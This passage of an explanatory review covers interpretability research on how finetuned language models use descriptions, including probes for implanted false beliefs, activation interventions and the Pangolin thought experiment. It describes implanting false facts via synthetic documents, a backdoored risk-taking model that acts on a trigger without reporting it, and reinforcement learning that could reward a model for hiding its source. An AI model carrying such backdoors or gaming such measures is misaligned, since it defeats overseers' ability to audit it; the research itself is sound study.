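In a second, stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that would separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted what they call an adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. Including the implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognizing material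 from synthetic documents.

| Kind of false fact | Standard truth probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Mostly classified as true | Detected none |
| Events before the training data ends | Mostly classified as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Mostly classified as true | Detected |
| Egregious | Less often classified as true | Detected |

The more plausible a false fact was, the more its representation resembled that of a true one. When the researchers fitted the adversarial probe without the implanted true facts, it detected more of the false events from before the end of the training data, but at least two still looked largely genuine.

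Prompted models scored about as high as finetuned ones on the standard probe, but they often abandoned the false facts when challenged. Telling the models to examine their beliefs critically also lowered the prompted models' probe scores more than the finetuned models'. A high score on the standard probe therefore does not show that a belief will last.

The probe results also depended on the format of the statements. When the researchers applied the probes to ordinary chat answers, the finetuned models scored moderately high, but so did the original model, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. The probes apparently did not transfer well to chats. Without the original model for comparison, the chat scores would have looked like further evidence of belief.

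A simple association between concepts could explain even the multiple-choice results. In the 200 items used to fit the probe, the right answer is usually also the one the model would expect, so the probe may detect expected answers rather than true ones. A model that had only linked cakes with 450°F would expect that temperature and could pass this test. Applying the probe to statements such as "Bakers never bake cakes at 450°F" would be more informative. A model that had learned the claim should represent this denial as false, while one that had learned only the link might represent it as true.

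### What the adversarial probe detected

The researchers next used a sparse autoencoder to examine what a probe of this kind responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, and the researchers looked at the 20 features whose directions aligned most strongly with the probe's, positively or negatively.

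Unsurprisingly, features for conspiracy theories and for false claims about geography and history pointed toward the implanted falsehoods. So did a feature for "what if" scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts a little like hypotheticals.

Other features pointed toward true facts and were active on text about things that are normal, traditional or cautious. Slocum and colleagues trace these to the synthetic documents, which often present the false fact as unexpected but true and contain more words for surprise than ordinary web text. The probe may therefore partly detect how the documents were written. The researchers caution that even if a probe can tell false facts from true ones, the model does not necessarily disbelieve the false ones.

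This model's training also left out the ordinary web pages that the researchers mixed in elsewhere. Unrelated text reduces the traces of finetuning, so the adversarial probe might have detected fewer falsehoods if they had included those pages.

### From Paris to crab

A probe can also help predict, before finetuning, whether a model will generalize from new training text. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tested this on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

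They started with relations that the models might already have learned, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then finetuned the models on statements about a fictional novel in which every place has an animal as its emblem. The emblem of Paris is a crab, for example, but no statement explains that the animal depends on the continent. Finally, they asked for the animal of a place not in the finetuning text, such as Munich, in a sentence worded differently from those in training. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so the models could differ only on the new places.

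Because the labels are random, the model can't rely on word associations from pretraining. Pretraining text may connect Munich with beer, but there is no reason to expect it to connect Munich with crabs more than with zebras. The researchers also excluded animals closely related in meaning to a relation's subjects or answers. "Munich" and "crab" never appear together in the finetuning text either, so the model can find the right animal only through something Munich shares with Paris and the other places labeled "crab".

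Before finetuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations for the place's name. They reduced each activation vector to 16 dimensions and tested the probe only on places they had not used to fit it or to choose the layer. They did not use the places reserved for testing the finetuned model in any of these steps. The score was the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

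They did this for 70 relations, including the one between a company and the city of its headquarters. In every model, relations that a probe could read well usually generalized well too. The table gives the range of correlations across the 11 models.

| Predictor of generalization | What the researchers controlled for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
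| Linear readability | Four properties at once | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall here means how often the original model could complete a sentence such as "Paris is located in". The other three properties were the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often those subjects appear in pretraining text. With all four controlled, readability still explained about half to two thirds of the remaining variation between relations. Readability's advantage over recall means a model may state a fact reliably without being able to build on it.

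The choice of animals hardly affected the correlations. In the smallest model, three random assignments gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts or events, gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93.

The model's errors are further evidence, because they concern individual places rather than whole relations. If the model calls Munich "zebra", the researchers can translate the mistake back into "Asia". If finetuning builds on the same structure that the probe reads, the model should tend to confuse Munich with Asian cities when the probe does. Across 37,571 errors, the probe's three highest-ranked answers included the model's wrong answer 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. For the original model's three highest-ranked answers, the figures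 were 11.5% and 7.3%. So the probe predicted the errors better than the original model's answers did, but it did not predict most of them.

This is good evidence against surface association in these tasks, but weaker evidence against similarity or bare concept association. Munich and Paris may have similar representations, which would help both the probe and the finetuned model. The link from Europe to crabs also connects concepts with no causal tie, and none of the training statements denied that link.

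If the result extends from facts to behavior, experimenters could still use the method before declarative training to check whether a linear probe can read the relevant concept from the original model's internal states. If it can't, a failure to generalize would be less surprising, and choosing another concept might work better than writing more descriptions.

### Counting words for falsehood

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. Their main behavioral measure was the belief rate, the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B also learned to act on such facts, but it did so without citing the prompt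 at most 20% of the time.

A model could achieve a high belief rate by playing along with a fact that it represents as false. To check for this, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026. The lens estimates which words the activations at a middle layer would lead the model to produce. It uses a matrix J, fitted separately for each layer, that approximates how changes in that layer's activations h affect the final layer. The model's own output step then converts the result into a score for every token:

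scores = U · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the vector, and U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't need examples of the property being detected. The researchers fitted it on 24 general texts.

At each position, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of words for falsehood or confusion. The list had 15 English terms, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese terms, because Qwen's middle layers produce words in both languages. The next table gives the average count just after the model has processed the fact, before it writes anything.

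| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | New false facts | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | True facts | 0.010 |

The third and fourth rows are a useful control. Models finetuned on one false fact stopped flagging that fact but still flagged others, so the low count mostly reflects what each model had learned. The model trained to accept facts in the prompt hardly distinguished new false facts from true ones.

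Finetuning might instead have changed the activations so much that a lens fitted on the original model no longer worked. The researchers tested this by fitting a new lens on each trained model, but the counts for true and false facts still differed by at most 0.004.

In another check, the researchers put a separate set of false statements either in the special part of the prompt or in the ordinary instructions. In the special part, the count fell from 1.46 in the original model to 0.01 or less in the trained ones. In the ordinary instructions, it fell almost as far, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. So training also made the models less likely to flag falsehoods in their instructions generally, which looks like a global shift.

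The lens has a particular weakness as a test of mediation, because it displays concepts as words. If it produced "German" and "Deutsch" from the activations for Latent's assistant, that would show that the alias had evoked the idea of German, but a chain of word associations could evoke it too.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This reward is almost the same as the belief rate, and the researchers warn that the model could earn it by no longer mentioning the prompt, without changing what it believes. The reward also covered the model's written reasoning, so a lack of doubts there is no longer independent evidence of belief.

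The reward did not use the lens, so the lens remained a partly independent check. After reinforcement learning, the more words for falsehood the lens produced while the model was answering, the less likely the model was to keep affirming a fact when challenged (a rank correlation of −0.37). The trained model showed no such relationship before reinforcement learning (0.03).

The same problem would arise if someone trained a model so that the lens showed few words about falsity. Anyone who uses a probe or lens to judge what a model has learned should not also use that measure in the training reward or to choose between versions of the model.

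### Representations that the model does not use

A concept can be readable from a model's activations without affecting what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the chance rate.

Models also vary in how much they use the information a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent the broader category that a word belongs to. Probes could recover the category in all four, but in Qwen3 14B, the directions that revealed it often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

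A probe can depend heavily on features that don't affect the model's behavior, even when the probe's overall direction does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features important only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%.

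Pangolin could easily produce such a mismatch. Berglund and colleagues concluded that the model was not using its descriptions after reinforcement learning rewarded German replies. The model might still have represented Pangolin as a German speaker, and a probe might have found that representation, even though the replies now came from the reward. A readout alone therefore cannot show that a concept mediates a behavior.

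A low probe score is also weak evidence that a representation plays no part in a model's behavior. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At the middle layers, probes could read little about the count from the parts of the activations that represent the objects, yet replacing those parts with the corresponding parts from another image changed the model's answer. At the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

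## Changing the model's internal states to test for mediation

To learn whether Pangolin's German replies depend on a representation that a probe has found, an experimenter has to change the representation, keep the prompt the same, and see what the model does.

### Removing and replacing a representation

Suppose that one direction in the model's activations represents a concept. Call it q, a vector of length 1. The amount of the concept in an activation vector h is the dot product h · q, and this edit removes it:

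h ← h − (h · q) q

In two dimensions, if h = (3, 1) and q = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2.6, and the edit turns h into (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with q is zero. The part of h at right angles to q stays the same. The experimenter makes this edit at one or more layers while the model processes the prompt, and the model continues from the edited numbers.

If the dot product is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero might make the model behave oddly just because the value is unusual. A less disruptive edit sets the dot product to its average over many prompts. To replace a concept, the experimenter sets the dot product to its value for a different prompt, so that a model given a question for Pangolin continues as if the question were for another chatbot.

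A representation is necessary for a behavior if removing it stops the behavior, and sufficient if adding it where it was absent produces the behavior. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires both for causal mediation, since a representation can meet one condition without the other. If a model has two separate routes to a German reply, removing either one changes nothing, so neither is necessary. And steering almost any model strongly enough toward German might make it answer in German, which reveals little about how the finetuned model does so without steering.

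Replacing part of a model's internal state is usually more convincing than removing it, because a replacement should produce a particular new behavior. Nonspecific damage to the activations could stop a model from writing German, but it is unlikely to make the model write fluent Spanish. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) describes a test of this kind on models that had learned a relation from examples in the prompt. Replacing only the few directions that represented the relation often switched the model's answers to another relation, while replacing all the other directions had very little effect.

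### Controls for an intervention

The first control repeats the edit at the same size but in random directions. Purely random directions make this a weak control because, as Minder and colleagues point out, activations have so many dimensions that a random direction may hardly affect anything the model computes. They instead used the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens, a direction the model probably does use.

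The second control tests whether removing the model's representation of Pangolin damages unrelated abilities. The model should still translate a sentence into German on request, answer in the role of other chatbots and write coherent English.

Neither control shows whether the direction represents a concept or only some words that go with it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built steering vectors for risk-taking in four models, without finetuning, and measured the effects on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Vectors built from task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, met this threshold in 11 of 16 tests of behavior.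 When they subtracted the parts of these vectors that matched surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained (95% interval: 18% to 47%).

Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person did worse. They passed 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but none of the 40 behavioral tests, so they changed the models' self-reports without affecting their gambling. An experimenter who edits Pangolin's representation should therefore count the replies in German rather than only ask the model which language Pangolin speaks.

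### The test for Pangolin under an alias

The test needs a second chatbot to swap in. Narwhal, described as replying in Spanish, will do.

1. Finetune a model on descriptions of both chatbots and on linking documents that give each a different maker. Pangolin's maker is Latent. Confirm that the model answers in German as Latent's assistant, since otherwise there is no behavior to explain.
2. Record activations at a middle layer for sentences that name Pangolin or Narwhal but have nothing to do with languages or makers, such as "Pangolin has a new logo". The difference between the two averages is a direction that distinguishes the chatbots.
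3. Subtract from it whatever matches the directions for German and Spanish, which the experimenter can find from ordinary requests for those languages. Otherwise the edit might change the language directly, without going through the chatbot.
4. Ask how Latent's assistant would answer a question about the weather, and set the direction to its average over many chatbots. Count the German replies and measure their log-odds.
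5. Ask again, this time with Narwhal's value in place of Pangolin's.
6. Repeat both edits with the control directions, and check that the edited model can still write German on request.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removal stops the German, and the swap produces Spanish | The reply depends on which chatbot the model represents |
| Removal stops the German, but the swap produces English | The direction matters, but it may not carry the chatbot's identity |
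| German continues after both edits | The alias leads to German by another route, or the experimenter found the wrong direction |
| German stops even when a user requests it | The edit removed too much |

A mere association between concepts could also produce the first result. The experimenter can rule this out by balancing the descriptions, as in a reversal test, with "Pangolin answers in German, not Spanish" and "Narwhal answers in Spanish, not German". A model that had learned only which concepts go together should then not switch languages after the swap.

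As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have run such a test on a model trained on descriptions of a behavior, although interventions on finetuned models were common by then. The closest experiments either used models trained on demonstrations or tested factual knowledge rather than behavior.

### Transplanting the habit of answering in German

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran the closest test of the behavior itself. They finetuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on demonstrations of 12 tasks, one of which was to answer everything in German.

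As a model processes a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, and later tokens use them through attention. Loos and Eberle had the finetuned model process the prompt and the original model write the answer from the finetuned model's cache. They also swapped the models' roles.

The finetuned model's cache was sufficient and necessary, or nearly so, for answering in German. The original model answered in German when given the finetuned model's cache, and the finetuned model mostly stopped doing so when given the original's. Refusing harmless requests followed the same pattern. New skills, such as extracting records into a data format, generally did not transfer, so they depended on the finetuned weights while generating the answer. Finetuning may therefore have changed how the model represents the prompt for behaviors it could already perform, such as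 Pangolin's German.

The results also show why necessity is hard to establish. With higher learning rates, or when training adjusted all the weights, the finetuned models relied less on the cache, and habits such as answering in German came closer to having two routes, each sufficient alone. An edit can also break the model. In a task that turned English requests into structured commands, replacing the finetuned models' cache with the original model's for the whole text, including the answer, caused repetition loops in 17% to 41% of answers. Counting only correct answers would not have distinguished this failure from the removal of a skill.

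Loos and Eberle next transferred the cache one token at a time. In Qwen2.5, one of the models, much of the shift toward German came from the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a chat) and the markers that separate turns. The user's question added little. The system prompt and markers were identical in every training example, so training could store the habit there. The name is the most constant token in Pangolin's descriptions, and finetuning might store the habit there instead. Transferring only the cache entries for "Pangolin", or for the alias, would test this.

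### One nearly constant vector

A habit stored in tokens that open every chat is not tied to any particular chatbot. Wang and colleagues found something similar but simpler in tasks that researchers had treated as examples of out-of-context reasoning. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter in a single layer often worked at least as well as adapters in every layer, and it let the researchers see exactly which vector finetuning added at each token.

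They compared 40 of these vectors for each of three tasks, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was pushing the model along almost the same line whether or not the text concerned the task.

The researchers then discarded the adapters and trained single steering vectors on the same data. Where they added the vector depended on the task:

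| Task | What the training examples showed | What the test asked | Where they added the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices that were always risky, or always safe | Whether the model is a risk-taker | Last token before the answer, in every prompt |
| Risk with a backdoor | Risky choices only when a trigger was present | Whether the model has a trigger | Last token before the answer, in every prompt |
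| Locations | Distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities | Which city it is, and facts about it | Only at the codename |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | What the function does | Only at the codename |

Outside the backdoor task, the steering vectors did as well as the adapters or better. In the backdoor task, both methods learned almost perfectly when to choose the risky option, but neither made the model report the trigger. Since the adapter also failed to make the model report it, this result does not show that the task needs more than a vector.

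Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the model's internal states on every prompt, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which help determine which earlier tokens each token attends to, the trigger stopped working. The same internal change can therefore produce different behavior depending on the prompt.

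The model was trained on examples in all four tasks, and training on descriptions might work differently. Restricting the adapter to one layer may also have favored a simple solution. Adapters in every layer almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, probably because they overfit the training examples.

The obvious vector for a disguised London is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for "City 12345". Adding it worked at early layers. But the vectors found by training pointed in very different directions from this one, and training again with another seed gave yet another vector. If many directions can produce the same behavior, an experimenter trying to remove a concept may remove one direction while the model uses another. German replies after the removal would then be poor evidence that no concept was involved.

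### Whether a constant push counts as mediation

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that finetuning is equivalent to steering when it adds a constant vector along a direction the model already uses for a persona. A model finetuned this way acts through a concept. If training pushes it toward risk in every prompt, its gambling, career advice and description of itself can all change together, because they draw on the same representation of risk. An association between particular words would not have such wide effects.

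In concept-mediated behavior, the input evokes the concept. A constant push instead activates the concept whatever the prompt contains, so it produces a global shift, even though the shift works through a concept. That may be all the training was supposed to achieve for a disposition such as caution, but it would be a failure for Pangolin, since the model would answer in German as Narwhal too.

A vector tied to a codename is much closer to what an experimenter hopes to find in Pangolin's case. It makes the model treat "City 12345" as London, so the model can answer questions about the city that its training never covered. However, Wang and colleagues chose to add the vector only at the codename. Their result shows that the right vector at the right word is enough to produce this behavior, but not whether ordinary finetuning would learn to confine the vector to that word.

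The cosine similarities cannot show whether the shift is global, because they ignore a vector's length, and taking absolute values also discards its sign. An adapter could add a long vector at "City 12345" and a very short one in text about the Battle of Trafalgar and still score close to 1. The experimenter should therefore compare the length of the added vector in prompts about Pangolin, in prompts about other chatbots and in unrelated text. Roughly equal lengths would suggest a global shift, but given the backdoor result, the experimenter would still have to check how the model answers as other chatbots.

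### Traces of the training documents in unrelated text

Declarative training can also shift a model's activations in a consistent direction, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues examined 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. They ran each finetuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

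These averages showed what the finetuning was about. When the researchers translated them into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the kind of model. When they added a scaled-up average to the activations of a model trained on documents about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced text headed "Cake Baking Method". An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but didn't have the information.

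To see whether the trace mattered, Minder and colleagues replaced each finetuned model's activation along that one direction with the original model's, using three small models and three sets of documents. This made all three models worse at predicting their training documents, by much more than the same edit along 64 control directions did. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models became slightly better, so the trace had been making their predictions there worse. For the Gemma model, the effect on web text was no larger than that of the control edits.

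This removal experiment used models trained on descriptions, but it measured how well they predict text, not how they behave. A model could become less inclined to write about baking and still believe that cakes bake at 450°F. To isolate the claim, an experimenter could train one model on documents that support 450°F and another on matching documents that support 350°F. A direction that separates the two models should contain less information about baking in general, because both models were trained on that subject.

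Mixing in other data provides indirect evidence that the trace and the fact are separate. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 substantially reduced the traces, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. The implanted facts weakened along with the trace in the smallest Llama model, but weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. So at least in the Qwen and Gemma models, the false facts do not seem to depend mainly on a push that is present in all text.

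### Where a model stores a fact and where it uses it

If the model does not store a fact as a change that affects all its text, it must store it somewhere more specific. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) looks for that place in models trained on plain statements. After finetuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often work out that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The paper divides the parts of the model involved in this inference into three groups.

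Informative components store the new fact. To find them, the researchers started from the original model and replaced the weights of one component C with its finetuned weights. If R is a measure of how well the model predicts the right answer, such as its log-probability, the component's score is:

informative(C) = R(original model with finetuned C) − R(original model)

Upstream components recognize "John Doe" in the prompt and pass it on in a form that retrieves the fact. Downstream components turn the retrieved "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Finetuning doesn't need to change either group, because pretraining has already taught the model to recognize names and to connect cities with languages.

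In OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, the location of the informative components depended on how the model had to use the fact. For John Doe's home, they were mostly in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. In a second dataset, the model needed the new fact at the last step. For instance, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. In this dataset, the informative components were in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt.

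Feng and colleagues confirmed this by freezing some layers during finetuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best.

| Layers frozen | New fact comes first (residents) | New fact comes second (mayors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The models recalled the new facts perfectly unless all the layers were frozen. Whether they could also use a recalled fact in an inference depended on where training had stored it.

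In Pangolin's alias test, the link from Latent to Pangolin comes first and the description of Pangolin second. If behavior works like these facts, a model whose late layers are frozen during training on the descriptions should still be able to answer in German when the prompt names Pangolin, but not when it mentions only Latent. The experiment would have to be run at several learning rates, because Feng and colleagues often saw models draw the inferences only at some rates.

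They also studied how a model learns to use stored facts. They invented a rule that gave every city an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". A model that learned the "dax" facts first and then their "wug" implications could later draw the implications of new facts. A model trained on the same sentences, but with all the implications first, mostly could not.

The researchers suspected that in the first case the model had learned a procedure for getting from a stored city to an animal. They isolated the weight changes from the second half of training and added them to another copy of the model, which had learned reshuffled facts that placed people in different cities. The table again shows average ranks.

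| Model | Implications of the reshuffled facts | Implications of the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| Plus changes from learning implications after facts | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Plus changes from learning implications alone | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The transplanted changes worked on facts they had not been paired with in training. Memorized answers would have favored the original implications, as they did in the last row. The 3.30 in the middle row suggests that the transplant also carried some memorized answers. Of the interventions on models trained on statements, this one gives the clearest sign of something more general than links between particular words, though it concerns facts about people rather than how a model behaves.

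It may also explain why demonstrations for other chatbots helped the Pangolin models so much. The demonstrations could have taught the model to act on a stored description. If so, they should help less when they all come before the descriptions. Nobody seems to have tried that order.

### Training only the new words

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained only their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. All the other weights stayed fixed, so whatever the model learned about the tokens had to be stored in those vectors.

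The training data stated simple axioms, such as that a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c, as yes-or-no questions with answers. The test questions used pairs that were not in the training data. In their preprint, Shaki and colleagues report results for three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Given only the minimum information needed to deduce the answers, the models did little better than their baselines. With additional examples of the relation's other properties, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights averaged 65%, against a baseline of 49%. So a vector for each new word can be enough for some reasoning, but the reasoning is unreliable.

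The model's accuracy on whether one token was smaller than another rose from 61% for tokens two steps apart in the chain to 90% for tokens nine steps apart. If the model worked through the chain step by step when asked, longer chains should have been harder. The tokens' embeddings, averaged over ten training runs, were arranged in order, much like the model's embeddings for ordinary numbers. Training seems to have placed the tokens along a scale, so that the model only had to compare two positions, and noise matters less when the positions are far apart.

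In the same experiments, the model apparently learned that neighboring tokens go together under "smaller than" but not which one is smaller, which looks like a bare association. After being told that a is smaller than b, it gave only 12% of its probability to the right answer when asked whether b is smaller than a, compared with 97% for tokens nine steps apart.

Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning takes place during training. Evans describes the same possibility in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. A model may retrieve several facts and combine them when asked, or it may have already combined them during training and only need to retrieve the result.

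This complicates the test for Pangolin. Training could merge "Latent released Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German" into a direct link from Latent to German. Removing the representation of Pangolin after training would then leave the German replies intact, even though the model had needed that representation to form the link. An experimenter who gets this result can repeat the finetuning with that representation removed throughout. If the model then learns unrelated facts as well as before but never learns to answer in German as Latent's assistant, it used the concept of Pangolin to learn the behavior in the original finetuning.
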